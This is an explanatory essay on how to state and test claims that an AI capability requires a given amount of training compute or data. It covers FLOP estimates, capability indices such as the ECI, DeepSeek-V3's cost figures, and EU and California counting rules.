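# Evidence that an AI capability requires a given amount of compute or data

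## What a compute requirement is and why it is hard to show

A compute requirement is the least compute anyone needs to produce an AI system with a given capability. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs for a task. Requirements can be defined the same way for other resources, especially training data. Legislators rely on claims about these minimums when they attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. So do the designers of treaties that would police only large clusters of chips, and some developers who argue that a model is safe because the next dangerous step would take more compute than a rogue user could gather.

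The running example is the claim that a model as capable as the best of 2026 requires at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute. To judge it, a reader has to know what training compute is used for, how much 10^26 FLOP is, and how to tell whether one model is as capable as another. Most of the difficulty is in showing that a model could not reach that capability with less compute.

### How developers make and run a large model

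A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over text not used in training, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that assigned every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8.

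Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and does not affect pretraining loss. The model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, a checker scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants.

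Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.279, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), yet their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. The effect is even clearer in OpenAI's models. o3, a model with heavy reinforcement learning, scored 149 against GPT-4.5's 137 despite a worse pretraining loss, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can only be compared within one company. A count of the training compute behind a capability therefore has to include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

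Running the finished model is called inference, and it does not change the parameters. Producing a single short answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. A model that reasons at length before it answers, or tries a problem many times, uses far more compute than one that gives a single short answer, and it often does better. Whether a model has a capability can therefore depend on how much inference compute its user allows.

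### What 10^26 FLOP amounts to

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Totals for large models run to 25 or more digits, so people write them as powers of ten. Each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is a hundred times 10^24.

Chips and weeks make the numbers easier to picture. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large runs get perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run takes roughly this long:

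| Training compute | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 41 weeks | 4 weeks |

The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to the dashboard *Trends in AI* from the research organization Epoch AI. If its owner could use all of that capacity for a single run at the same efficiency, 10^26 FLOP would take about two days. The biggest companies can now easily use an amount of compute that strained the whole industry a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Some of that growth came from more and better chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs.

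### How researchers measure a capability

The simplest measure of a capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions usually scored by the share answered correctly. For longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, testers have the model attempt each task repeatedly and record how often it succeeds. The evaluation organization METR uses such success rates to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate.

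Single benchmarks wear out quickly. A weak model and a very weak one both score near zero, two very strong ones both score near 100%, and only in between does the score carry much information. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting many benchmarks at once with one formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, and the predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. A least-squares fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks.

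To anchor the scale, the paper fixes the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83%, 92.5% and 93.4%. The test still separates GPT-4 from the other two, but the predicted scores for o3 and GPT-5 are less than a percentage point apart, so only harder benchmarks can rank them.

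The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date, currently from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Ten points should be an equally large step anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

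Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record at 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. In the running example, "as capable as the best of 2026" can therefore mean an ECI of 174, if "the best" covers only models the public can use. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's internal version of the index, which is based on its own tests, puts Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and an unreleased model from November at 186.3. A claim that does not name its index therefore leaves the capability level uncertain by several points. The ranking is also uncertain within a single index. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the June model, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7.

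Ho and colleagues grant that a single number cannot cleanly represent capability, but they defend using one as the simplest approach that works. There is decent support for this, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. But there are exceptions. Newer Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark, several fell short on one that uses images, and a highly specialized model can get a low ECI while being very good in its own field. Proof that an ECI of 174 takes a great deal of compute would therefore be weak evidence of how much it takes to be good at one dangerous thing. Developers can also tune a model to popular benchmarks, so a model trained with little compute could get an inflated score and be mistaken for a counterexample to a requirement claim.

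### Used, enough, cheapest and required

Suppose everyone agrees on the capability, call it $k$, and on the set $M$ of permitted methods, meaning all the ways of training and running a model that the claim is supposed to cover. Each method $m$ costs some training compute $C(m)$ and yields a model of some capability $K(m)$. The compute requirement is then the cheapest way in:

$$C^*(k) = \min\{\,C(m) : m \in M,\ K(m) \ge k\,\}$$

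An amount $S$ is enough to reach $k$ if $C^*(k) \le S$. Somebody can prove this by training a single model with $S$ and testing that it reaches $k$. The claim that $k$ requires at least $R$ means that $C^*(k) \ge R$, which is a claim about every method in $M$, including those nobody has thought of yet. If ten companies reach $k$, and the least compute any of them used was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then $C^*(k)$ is at most 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but it could be 10^26 or 10^23. More successes could lower this upper bound, but no number of them can establish a lower bound.

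Failed attempts are slightly better evidence of a compute requirement. A run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP that falls short of $k$ rules out that recipe at that amount of compute, and perhaps similar recipes. A long record of capable people trying hard to reach $k$ with less compute and failing is real evidence. Such records are rarer than they seem, because the leading companies mostly use their compute to get the best model they can, and seldom to find out how little compute they need to reproduce a model they already have.

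In practice, arguments about compute slide between four statements.

The amount of compute or data a developer *used* is a historical fact, and often poorly known. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on the model's benchmark scores. Citing such an estimate as evidence that those scores require that much compute is circular.

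If a model has a capability, the compute and data used to train it were enough for it, provided the count is complete. But some of that compute or data may not have been needed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but that testers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The article mentions a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked other companies' improvements in method.

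Researchers who fix a training recipe and ask how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data are looking for the mix that needs the least compute with that recipe. They usually find it with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. They call this mix "compute-optimal", which is easy to mistake for a requirement, but it gives the minimum compute for only one recipe, and a better recipe has a lower minimum.

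What is *required* is the minimum over all permitted recipes. For a run that reached the capability with a given method, the amounts always stand in this order:

$$\text{required} \;\le\; \text{cheapest for that method} \;\le\; \text{used}$$

The gaps between the terms of the inequality can be any size. The most common mistake in this area is to reason from right to left, inferring "it takes 10^26" from "they used 10^26".

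On December 4, 2026, Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them much less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, because the disclosure covered only "most" models.

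Nesov is right about that, so the disclosure does not refute the running example. To refute it, a run below 10^26 FLOP would have to produce a model at 174. Kaplan, who sees the training logs, expects something close to this, but that is only a forecast. According to 机器之心's summary, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run going above 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov then estimated that if Fable 5.0 "needed" 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that arrived later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, a model at that level still needs 10^26 FLOP, and one at the level of Fable 5.2 needs more. The arithmetic is correct, but 3 × 10^26 is a guess at how much compute Anthropic used, and dividing it by three gives a guess at how much would be enough with one particular set of newer methods. The estimate doesn't show whether some other method could reach the same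 level with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the question in the running example.

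## Stating the claim: the amount, the conditions and the sense of "required"

The claim that a capability "requires 10^26 FLOP" can be true for one developer but not another, and it can stop being true within months. Before testing such a claim, someone has to write down the conditions the speaker assumed. Linguists and logicians have worked out fairly exactly how such conditions affect sentences with "must" and "have to", and their account applies to claims about compute with little change.

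### What "have to" takes for granted

The standard example comes from the linguist Kjell Johan Sæbø: "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train." According to von Fintel and Iatridou's *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters* (2006), this sentence is true if, given local facts such as the subway map, you take the A train in every situation in which you reach Harlem. A single other route makes it false. They add a traveler who could also take a taxi but is unwilling to pay for one. That traveler would certainly take the train but doesn't have to. Rich AI developers may likewise have a route open to them that needs less compute or data but that none of them has bothered to take.

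"Ought to" is weaker than "have to". If the A and C trains both go to Harlem, and a footballer you want to meet is on the C train, you ought to take the C train, but you don't have to. Advice to use the "compute-optimal" mix of model size and data is also an "ought", since it identifies the best option without ruling out the others.

Adding "only" to "have to" turns a claim that something is required into a claim that it is enough. *Anatomy of a Modal* (von Fintel and Iatridou, 2005) gives the example "To find good cheese you only have to go to the North End", a district of Boston. The speaker means that the North End is enough, and leaves open whether other places sell good cheese. Likewise, "to match the best model you only have to use 10^26 FLOP" means that 10^26 FLOP is enough.

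The speaker chooses which facts to hold fixed. In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (1977), the linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that such words always have their meaning relative to some background. The encyclopedia article *Modality and Language* illustrates her later version of the theory with a driver, Robin, who has double-parked in a city that forbids it. "Robin must pay a fine" is true if we hold Robin's parking fixed and ask what the bylaws then require. It is false if we consider only situations in which everyone obeys the bylaws, because in those nobody double-parks and Robin pays nothing. Someone who says a capability requires a certain amount of compute may be holding fixed today's training methods, one company's methods, or nothing except mathematics.

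The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) makes the same point with a locked door. Using the key is necessary for opening the door "without violence", but not for opening it with a crowbar. On the standard account, "if I opened the door, I used the key" is equivalent to "if I did not use the key, I did not open the door". The running example can be restated the same way as "no method that uses less than 10^26 FLOP produces a model this capable". This form is more useful to a tester because it describes what would count as a counterexample.

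The standard account has a well-known defect. It counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A and B are both true, so the sun's being made of gas becomes a necessary condition for elephants having four legs. People can make the same mistake with lists of past training runs. If every company that has reached some capability had its offices in California, nobody would conclude that the capability requires being in California. "Every successful run used at least 10^26 FLOP" is the same kind of statement, and it supports a requirement only when there is a further reason to believe one.

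### A template for the claim

A requirement claim that evidence can bear on has this form:

> As of *date*, no *permitted method* lets *actor*, starting from *existing models and data* and using less than *amount* of *resource*, produce a system that reaches *passing score* on *test* at *success rate* and within *inference budget*.

Here is one way to fill in the blanks for the running example. Several of the choices are arbitrary, and changing any of them changes the claim.

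| Blank | Running example |
|---|---|
| Capability and passing score | At least 174 on the ECI, November 2026 edition |
| Success rate | Average over repeated attempts at each benchmark |
| Resource and amount | 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including reinforcement learning |
| Permitted methods | Depends on the sense of "required" |
| Inference budget | At most a million tokens per question |
| Existing models and data | Public text, but no trained model |
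| Actor | Any company or government |
| Date | December 5, 2026 |

A claim that defines a capability by a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should also give the edition of the index, because a model's score can change between editions. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 in May 2026 and at 161.3 in a later table. The choice of test matters more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 trial in which Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. "As capable as Fable 5.2" and "as capable as an employee" are therefore different capabilities, and knowing the compute required for one is little help in estimating the compute required for the other.

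A claim about required compute or data should state the success rate and the inference budget together. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how much work it takes to achieve a result, compares two models that solve a task on 10% and 40% of independent attempts. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, the weaker model needs 22 attempts and the stronger one needs 5. Suppose a checker can pick out the correct answer. With a budget of 22 attempts, both models have the capability at a 90% success rate, but with a budget of 5, only the stronger one does. A larger inference budget can thus turn a model trained with less compute or data into a counterexample to the claimed requirement.

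The ECI gives each model one score, whatever its reasoning setting. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 has a score of 158.6 at both "low" and "xhigh". Someone who cites an ECI score in a requirement claim therefore has to add the setting, because the score alone does not specify the reasoning budget.

Developers can also improve a model after training, with better prompts, tools or a little fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures such an improvement by looking for a small model that, with the improvement, outperforms a larger one. If the larger model took five times as much training compute, the improvement is equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in training compute. A capability could then require five times as much compute under a claim that forbids the improvement as under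 one that allows it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that it is unclear when in a model's lifecycle to measure its performance. In the template, the speaker chooses when and has to state the choice.

The last two blanks, actor and date, interact. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models three actors with large, medium and small compute budgets. At first, none can reach a certain capability. As methods improve, the actor with the large budget reaches it, and later the one with the medium budget does too, without either spending more. By then, the actor with the large budget can train a considerably better model. So the claim that "nobody can do this with less than a billion dollars of compute" may be accurate when written but wrong a year later.

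### The requirement as a minimum over methods

Once the capability $k$ is fixed, the minimum $C^*$ depends only on the set $M$ of permitted methods, so it can be written $C^*(M)$.

Adding methods can lower this minimum or leave it alone, but never raise it:

$$M \subseteq M' \;\Rightarrow\; C^*(M') \le C^*(M)$$

Every method in $M$ that reaches $k$ is also in $M'$, so the least compute needed to reach $k$ with a method in $M'$ is no more than the least needed with a method in $M$. Suppose $M$ contains only two methods that reach 174, one using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the other 1.5 × 10^26. The requirement is then 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the running example is true. Adding a method that reaches 174 with 10^27 FLOP doesn't change this, but adding one that does so with 4 × 10^25 lowers the requirement to that amount and makes the running example false.

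A lower bound on compute or data that holds for a wide set of methods also holds for every narrower set within it, but a lower bound for one method does not establish one for other methods. If any method succeeds with less than the claimed amount, the claim is false for every set that includes that method.

$M$ widens when the template allows a bigger inference budget, a later date, more actors, or more existing models to build on. Each change can lower the requirement but never raise it. Someone can always make a claim true by tightening these conditions, so a reader should check that $M$ is wide enough for the claim's intended use. For example, a law meant to catch every developer of a dangerous model needs a claim that covers every developer's methods.

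If no method in $M$ reaches $k$, there is no minimum, and by convention $C^*(M) = \infty$. The requirement claim is then true for every amount. For a person who doesn't know how to train a model, "A model at 174 requires at least 10^26 FLOP" is true, but so is the same sentence with 10^40.

### From scratch, or given what exists

Sunehag uses "acquisition depth" to mean the least work needed to get from a given starting state to a system with a stated capability. Fine-tuning a pretrained model can take far less work than training from random parameters, so the same capability often has a much lower acquisition depth from an existing model than from scratch.

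Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, then publishes both the pretrained model and the finished one. The developer's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A second team that downloads the pretrained model and repeats only the reinforcement learning gets the same result with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A third team downloads the finished model and uses no training compute.

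Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this last case common. In Epoch AI's table, the best model with unrestricted open weights is GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, with an ECI of 152.7. Anyone with enough storage and chips to run GLM-5.2 can now reach an ECI of 152 without using any training compute, however much the model took to train. If a developer publishes the weights of a model at 174, the training compute required for that level, given what exists, will fall to zero the same day, even if nobody has found a better training method.

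A new model can also depend on earlier models through its training data. Developers sometimes train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This dependence also happens unintentionally when developers pretrain on selected code from sites such as GitHub. Sunehag cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, as programmers increasingly worked with AI agents. A model trained "from scratch" in late 2026 may therefore learn from code that earlier models helped to write. A strict from-scratch claim would have to exclude that code or count some of the compute used to produce it.

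Which version to use depends on the question. An estimate of what a small group could do next month should include every model the group could download or steal, while an estimate of what a country would need without access to foreign models should exclude them. Access to existing models can't increase the compute or data required, so the from-scratch figure is always at least as high. Using it for the small group can therefore make the group look further from the capability than it is.

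### Five senses of "required"

What remains is to choose the permitted methods. Five choices cover most of what people mean by "required", here from strongest to weakest:

| Sense | Permitted methods | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| No possible method | Everything that could work | A mathematical proof |
| No method found by a given date | Whatever anyone finds by then | Past rates of improvement, forecasts |
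| No method now known | Whatever somebody knows today | Serious attempts that failed, developers' own records |
| No variation of one recipe | The recipe with other model sizes, data amounts and run lengths | Training runs at several scales |
| Nothing within one actor's means | What that actor can carry out | An inventory of its chips, staff, data and access to models |

The first four sets are nested, so a claim that is true in one of these senses is also true in those below it, down to the single recipe. The actor's set doesn't fit neatly into this order, because a leading company may have secret methods and a small group may know excellent methods that it cannot afford.

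Taken literally, the running example is false if it means that no possible method uses less. A short program could contain the parameters of Fable 5.2 as a list of numbers and write them to a file without doing any training. Nobody could have written this program without first training the model, but it still counts as a possible method. Sunehag rules it out by limiting how much information a method may receive as input, and shows why the limit matters with a procedure that searches for a secret string of 20 binary digits. With no hints, the procedure may need about a million tests. Each correct digit supplied in advance halves that number, so ten digits leave about a thousand tests and all twenty leave one. With a tight limit on such help, the strongest version of the running example becomes a serious claim, but nobody has proved it.

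The running example is probably also false if "required" means that no method anyone will have found by the end of 2027 could reach the same level with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025 with an ECI of 150.0, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 149.7 in April 2026 with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24, about a seventh as much. If Fable 5.2 took as much compute as Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, another sevenfold drop would reduce the compute needed to reach its level to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the summer of 2027.

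I would not put much weight on the exact factor.

The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to benchmarks. Even with a fourfold gap, the result would fall on the wrong side of the threshold only if Fable 5.2 took more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

"No method now known" does not specify whose knowledge counts, which *Modality and Language* notes is often left to context. The claim in the running example may well be true of public methods, since nobody has published a recipe and shown that it reaches 174 with less than 10^26 FLOP. But this is weak support, because there is no public record of anyone taking the best open recipes to 9 × 10^25 FLOP and falling short. Anthropic's staff know how much compute Fable 5.2 took. If it took less than 10^26 FLOP, the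 claim is already false once their methods count.

The running example can be true of a single recipe, and the evidence for it can be quite good. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 147.1, according to Epoch AI. Less compute with the same recipe should give a weaker model, so a run below 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly miss 174, which is 27 points above Grok 4's score. This implies little about other recipes, since Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.4 in the same table with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of Grok 4's compute. A large amount of compute can therefore be what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an "INUS condition". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a part that is not enough by itself but that one particular sufficient combination needs, even though other combinations would also be sufficient.

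For a single actor, the answer depends on its chips and the methods it knows. A group with 100 H100 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% efficiency. No known method reaches 174 from scratch with so little compute, so the running example is true of this group, but only trivially, because it would also be true if the amount were 10^40. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks if the whole site worked on one run at the same efficiency. Since Huawei has enough chips for such a run, whether it needs that much compute depends on the methods its engineers know.

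Suppose a particular group can gather at most $B$ FLOP. To argue that it cannot build a model at 174, one must show that $C^*(M) > B$, where $M$ contains everything the group could do, including downloading or stealing a model that someone else has trained. This does not require the figure of 10^26.

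## Counting the compute and other resources

Comparing a training run with the 10^26 FLOP in the running example requires counts that include the same things. Developers rarely publish a total, and the totals they do publish cover different parts of the work. Undercounting can make a model look like a counterexample to a requirement claim when it isn't one, and overcounting can hide a real counterexample.

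### Two ways to estimate training compute

The quickest estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so computing the prediction takes about $2N$ FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another $4N$, so training takes about $6N$ FLOP per token. $N$ counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network.

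The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute on longer texts. This omission usually has little effect on the estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed one.

The other estimate uses the hardware:

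$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, typically 20% to 60% for language models.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has enough detail to try both methods. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pretraining data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

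$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China. The H800's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With utilisation $U$, the hardware estimate is

$$(2.664 \times 10^{6}) \times 3600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times U \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24} \times U\ \text{FLOP}$$

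The two estimates agree if $U$ is about 35%. That value is plausible, but the agreement doesn't independently confirm the estimates, because anything from 20% to 60% would also have been plausible and would have given between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The comparison is better at catching large errors. For example, if DeepSeek had used ten times as many tokens in the reported chip hours, its chips would have had to run far above their peak speed.

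*Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models whose developers disclosed the necessary details. Estimates can be much less accurate when outsiders have to guess the inputs. In the comments on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models after the company disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. He went from 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, to 450 billion and 60 tokens per active parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of inputs looked reasonable to a well-informed outsider, but the resulting estimates fall on opposite sides of the amount in the running example.

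### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's report also has a cost table, which became much better known than the FLOP count:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is an estimate of the cost of renting chips for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, though people often quote it as the cost of developing the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries. The rental price is assumed, and at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour the same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

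The research can cost far more than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, a $5.6 million final run would imply total R&D compute spending of about $25 million to $58 million.

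These percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap between them is probably smaller in FLOP than in dollars.

Whether to count the experiments depends on the claim. An estimate of what it takes to discover the recipe should include them, but an estimate of what a group needs once it knows the recipe should not, because that group can skip most of them. DeepSeek's figure is therefore good evidence that about $6 million of rented compute was enough for a team that had the recipe, the data and the other models it drew on, but poor evidence that a newcomer could produce the same model with $6 million.

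Breakdowns during the final run usually matter much less. During Llama 3's training a chip failed about every three hours, but *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat part of the run.

### Other compute that a headline figure can omit

Post-training, including reinforcement learning, took only 0.2% of the chip hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that post-training took about 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. So a figure that covers only pretraining could leave out about a fifth of a model's compute.

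Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. Much of the work is generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s but at most 20% for reinforcement learning. Applying the pretraining figure to all of a developer's chip hours would overestimate the compute used.

The $6ND$ formula leaves out the compute used to generate training data if $D$ counts only the tokens used for training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so the formula would miss more than 99% of the compute.

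Synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training, raises the same problem. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length, and the developer trains it on the best ten. Generating a token takes about $2N$ FLOP and training on one takes about $6N$, so generating the answers takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. Counting only the training would leave out more than three quarters of the total compute.

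If a stronger model wrote the training data, the compute used to train that model can be counted or left out. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from an R1 model, and the cost table has no entry for training this teacher. Whether a model is a counterexample can depend on this choice. Suppose someone reaches an ECI of 174 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP by training on the outputs of a teacher that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This would refute the claim that a developer with access to existing models needs 10^26 FLOP to reach that score, but not the running example, which is about developers starting from scratch.

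Developers also keep training older models instead of starting from scratch. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining. If a base model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer adds 3 × 10^25, the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, although neither run reached 10^26. A company's total should include each base model's compute only once, however many released models share it.

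A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. FP8, an 8-bit format, typically allows twice as many operations per second as BF16, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. At that ratio and equal utilisation, a cluster that performs 10^26 FLOP in BF16 could perform 4.4 × 10^26 in FP8 in the same time.

DeepSeek trained V3 partly in FP8, which complicates the hardware estimate but doesn't change the $6ND$ estimate. The implied utilisation falls from 35% to 23% if we use Denain and Wu's FP8 peak of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Combining that peak with a utilisation of 35% would give 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about one and a half times the $6ND$ estimate.

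The usual convention is to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical format. *Training Compute Thresholds* defends this on the grounds that models trained with the same number of operations in 32-bit and 16-bit formats perform almost equally well. But the paper departs from this convention for a design with one-bit parameters. It suggests replacing the 6 in $6ND$ with 0.16 because the arithmetic uses about a 38th of the energy, so the result measures energy rather than the number of operations.

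### Resources that FLOP do not measure

A claim about data has to distinguish unique tokens from training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the same model once on 10 trillion unique tokens would take the same compute but 164 times as much data.

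Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to check the results. Building them takes expert work, and running the checks can take time on ordinary processors. Neither formula counts the expert work or the processor time.

Memory and the connections between chips also limit what a group can do. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least nine 80-gigabyte chips, even though only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Training takes even more memory. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but weaker memory and connections, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for it.

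Elapsed time can rule out a training run that a group could otherwise afford. DeepSeek finished pretraining in about 54 days on 2,048 chips. At the same efficiency, 100 chips would have taken about three years, and the result would have been out of date by then.

Skilled staff are the hardest resource to count. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own software to keep chips working while data moved between them, and a weaker team would have needed more chip hours for the same model. Spending on staff is a crude measure of their skill, and the figure is often unavailable. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate staff costs from other expenses when it broke down Anthropic's spending.

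### Counting rules in the EU and California

Laws that set compute thresholds need a rule for which compute to count. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's non-binding guidelines explain how to count towards it. California's SB 53 (2025), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and has a much shorter counting rule.

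| Item | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Original training of an older base | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly available synthetic data | May be left out | Not mentioned |
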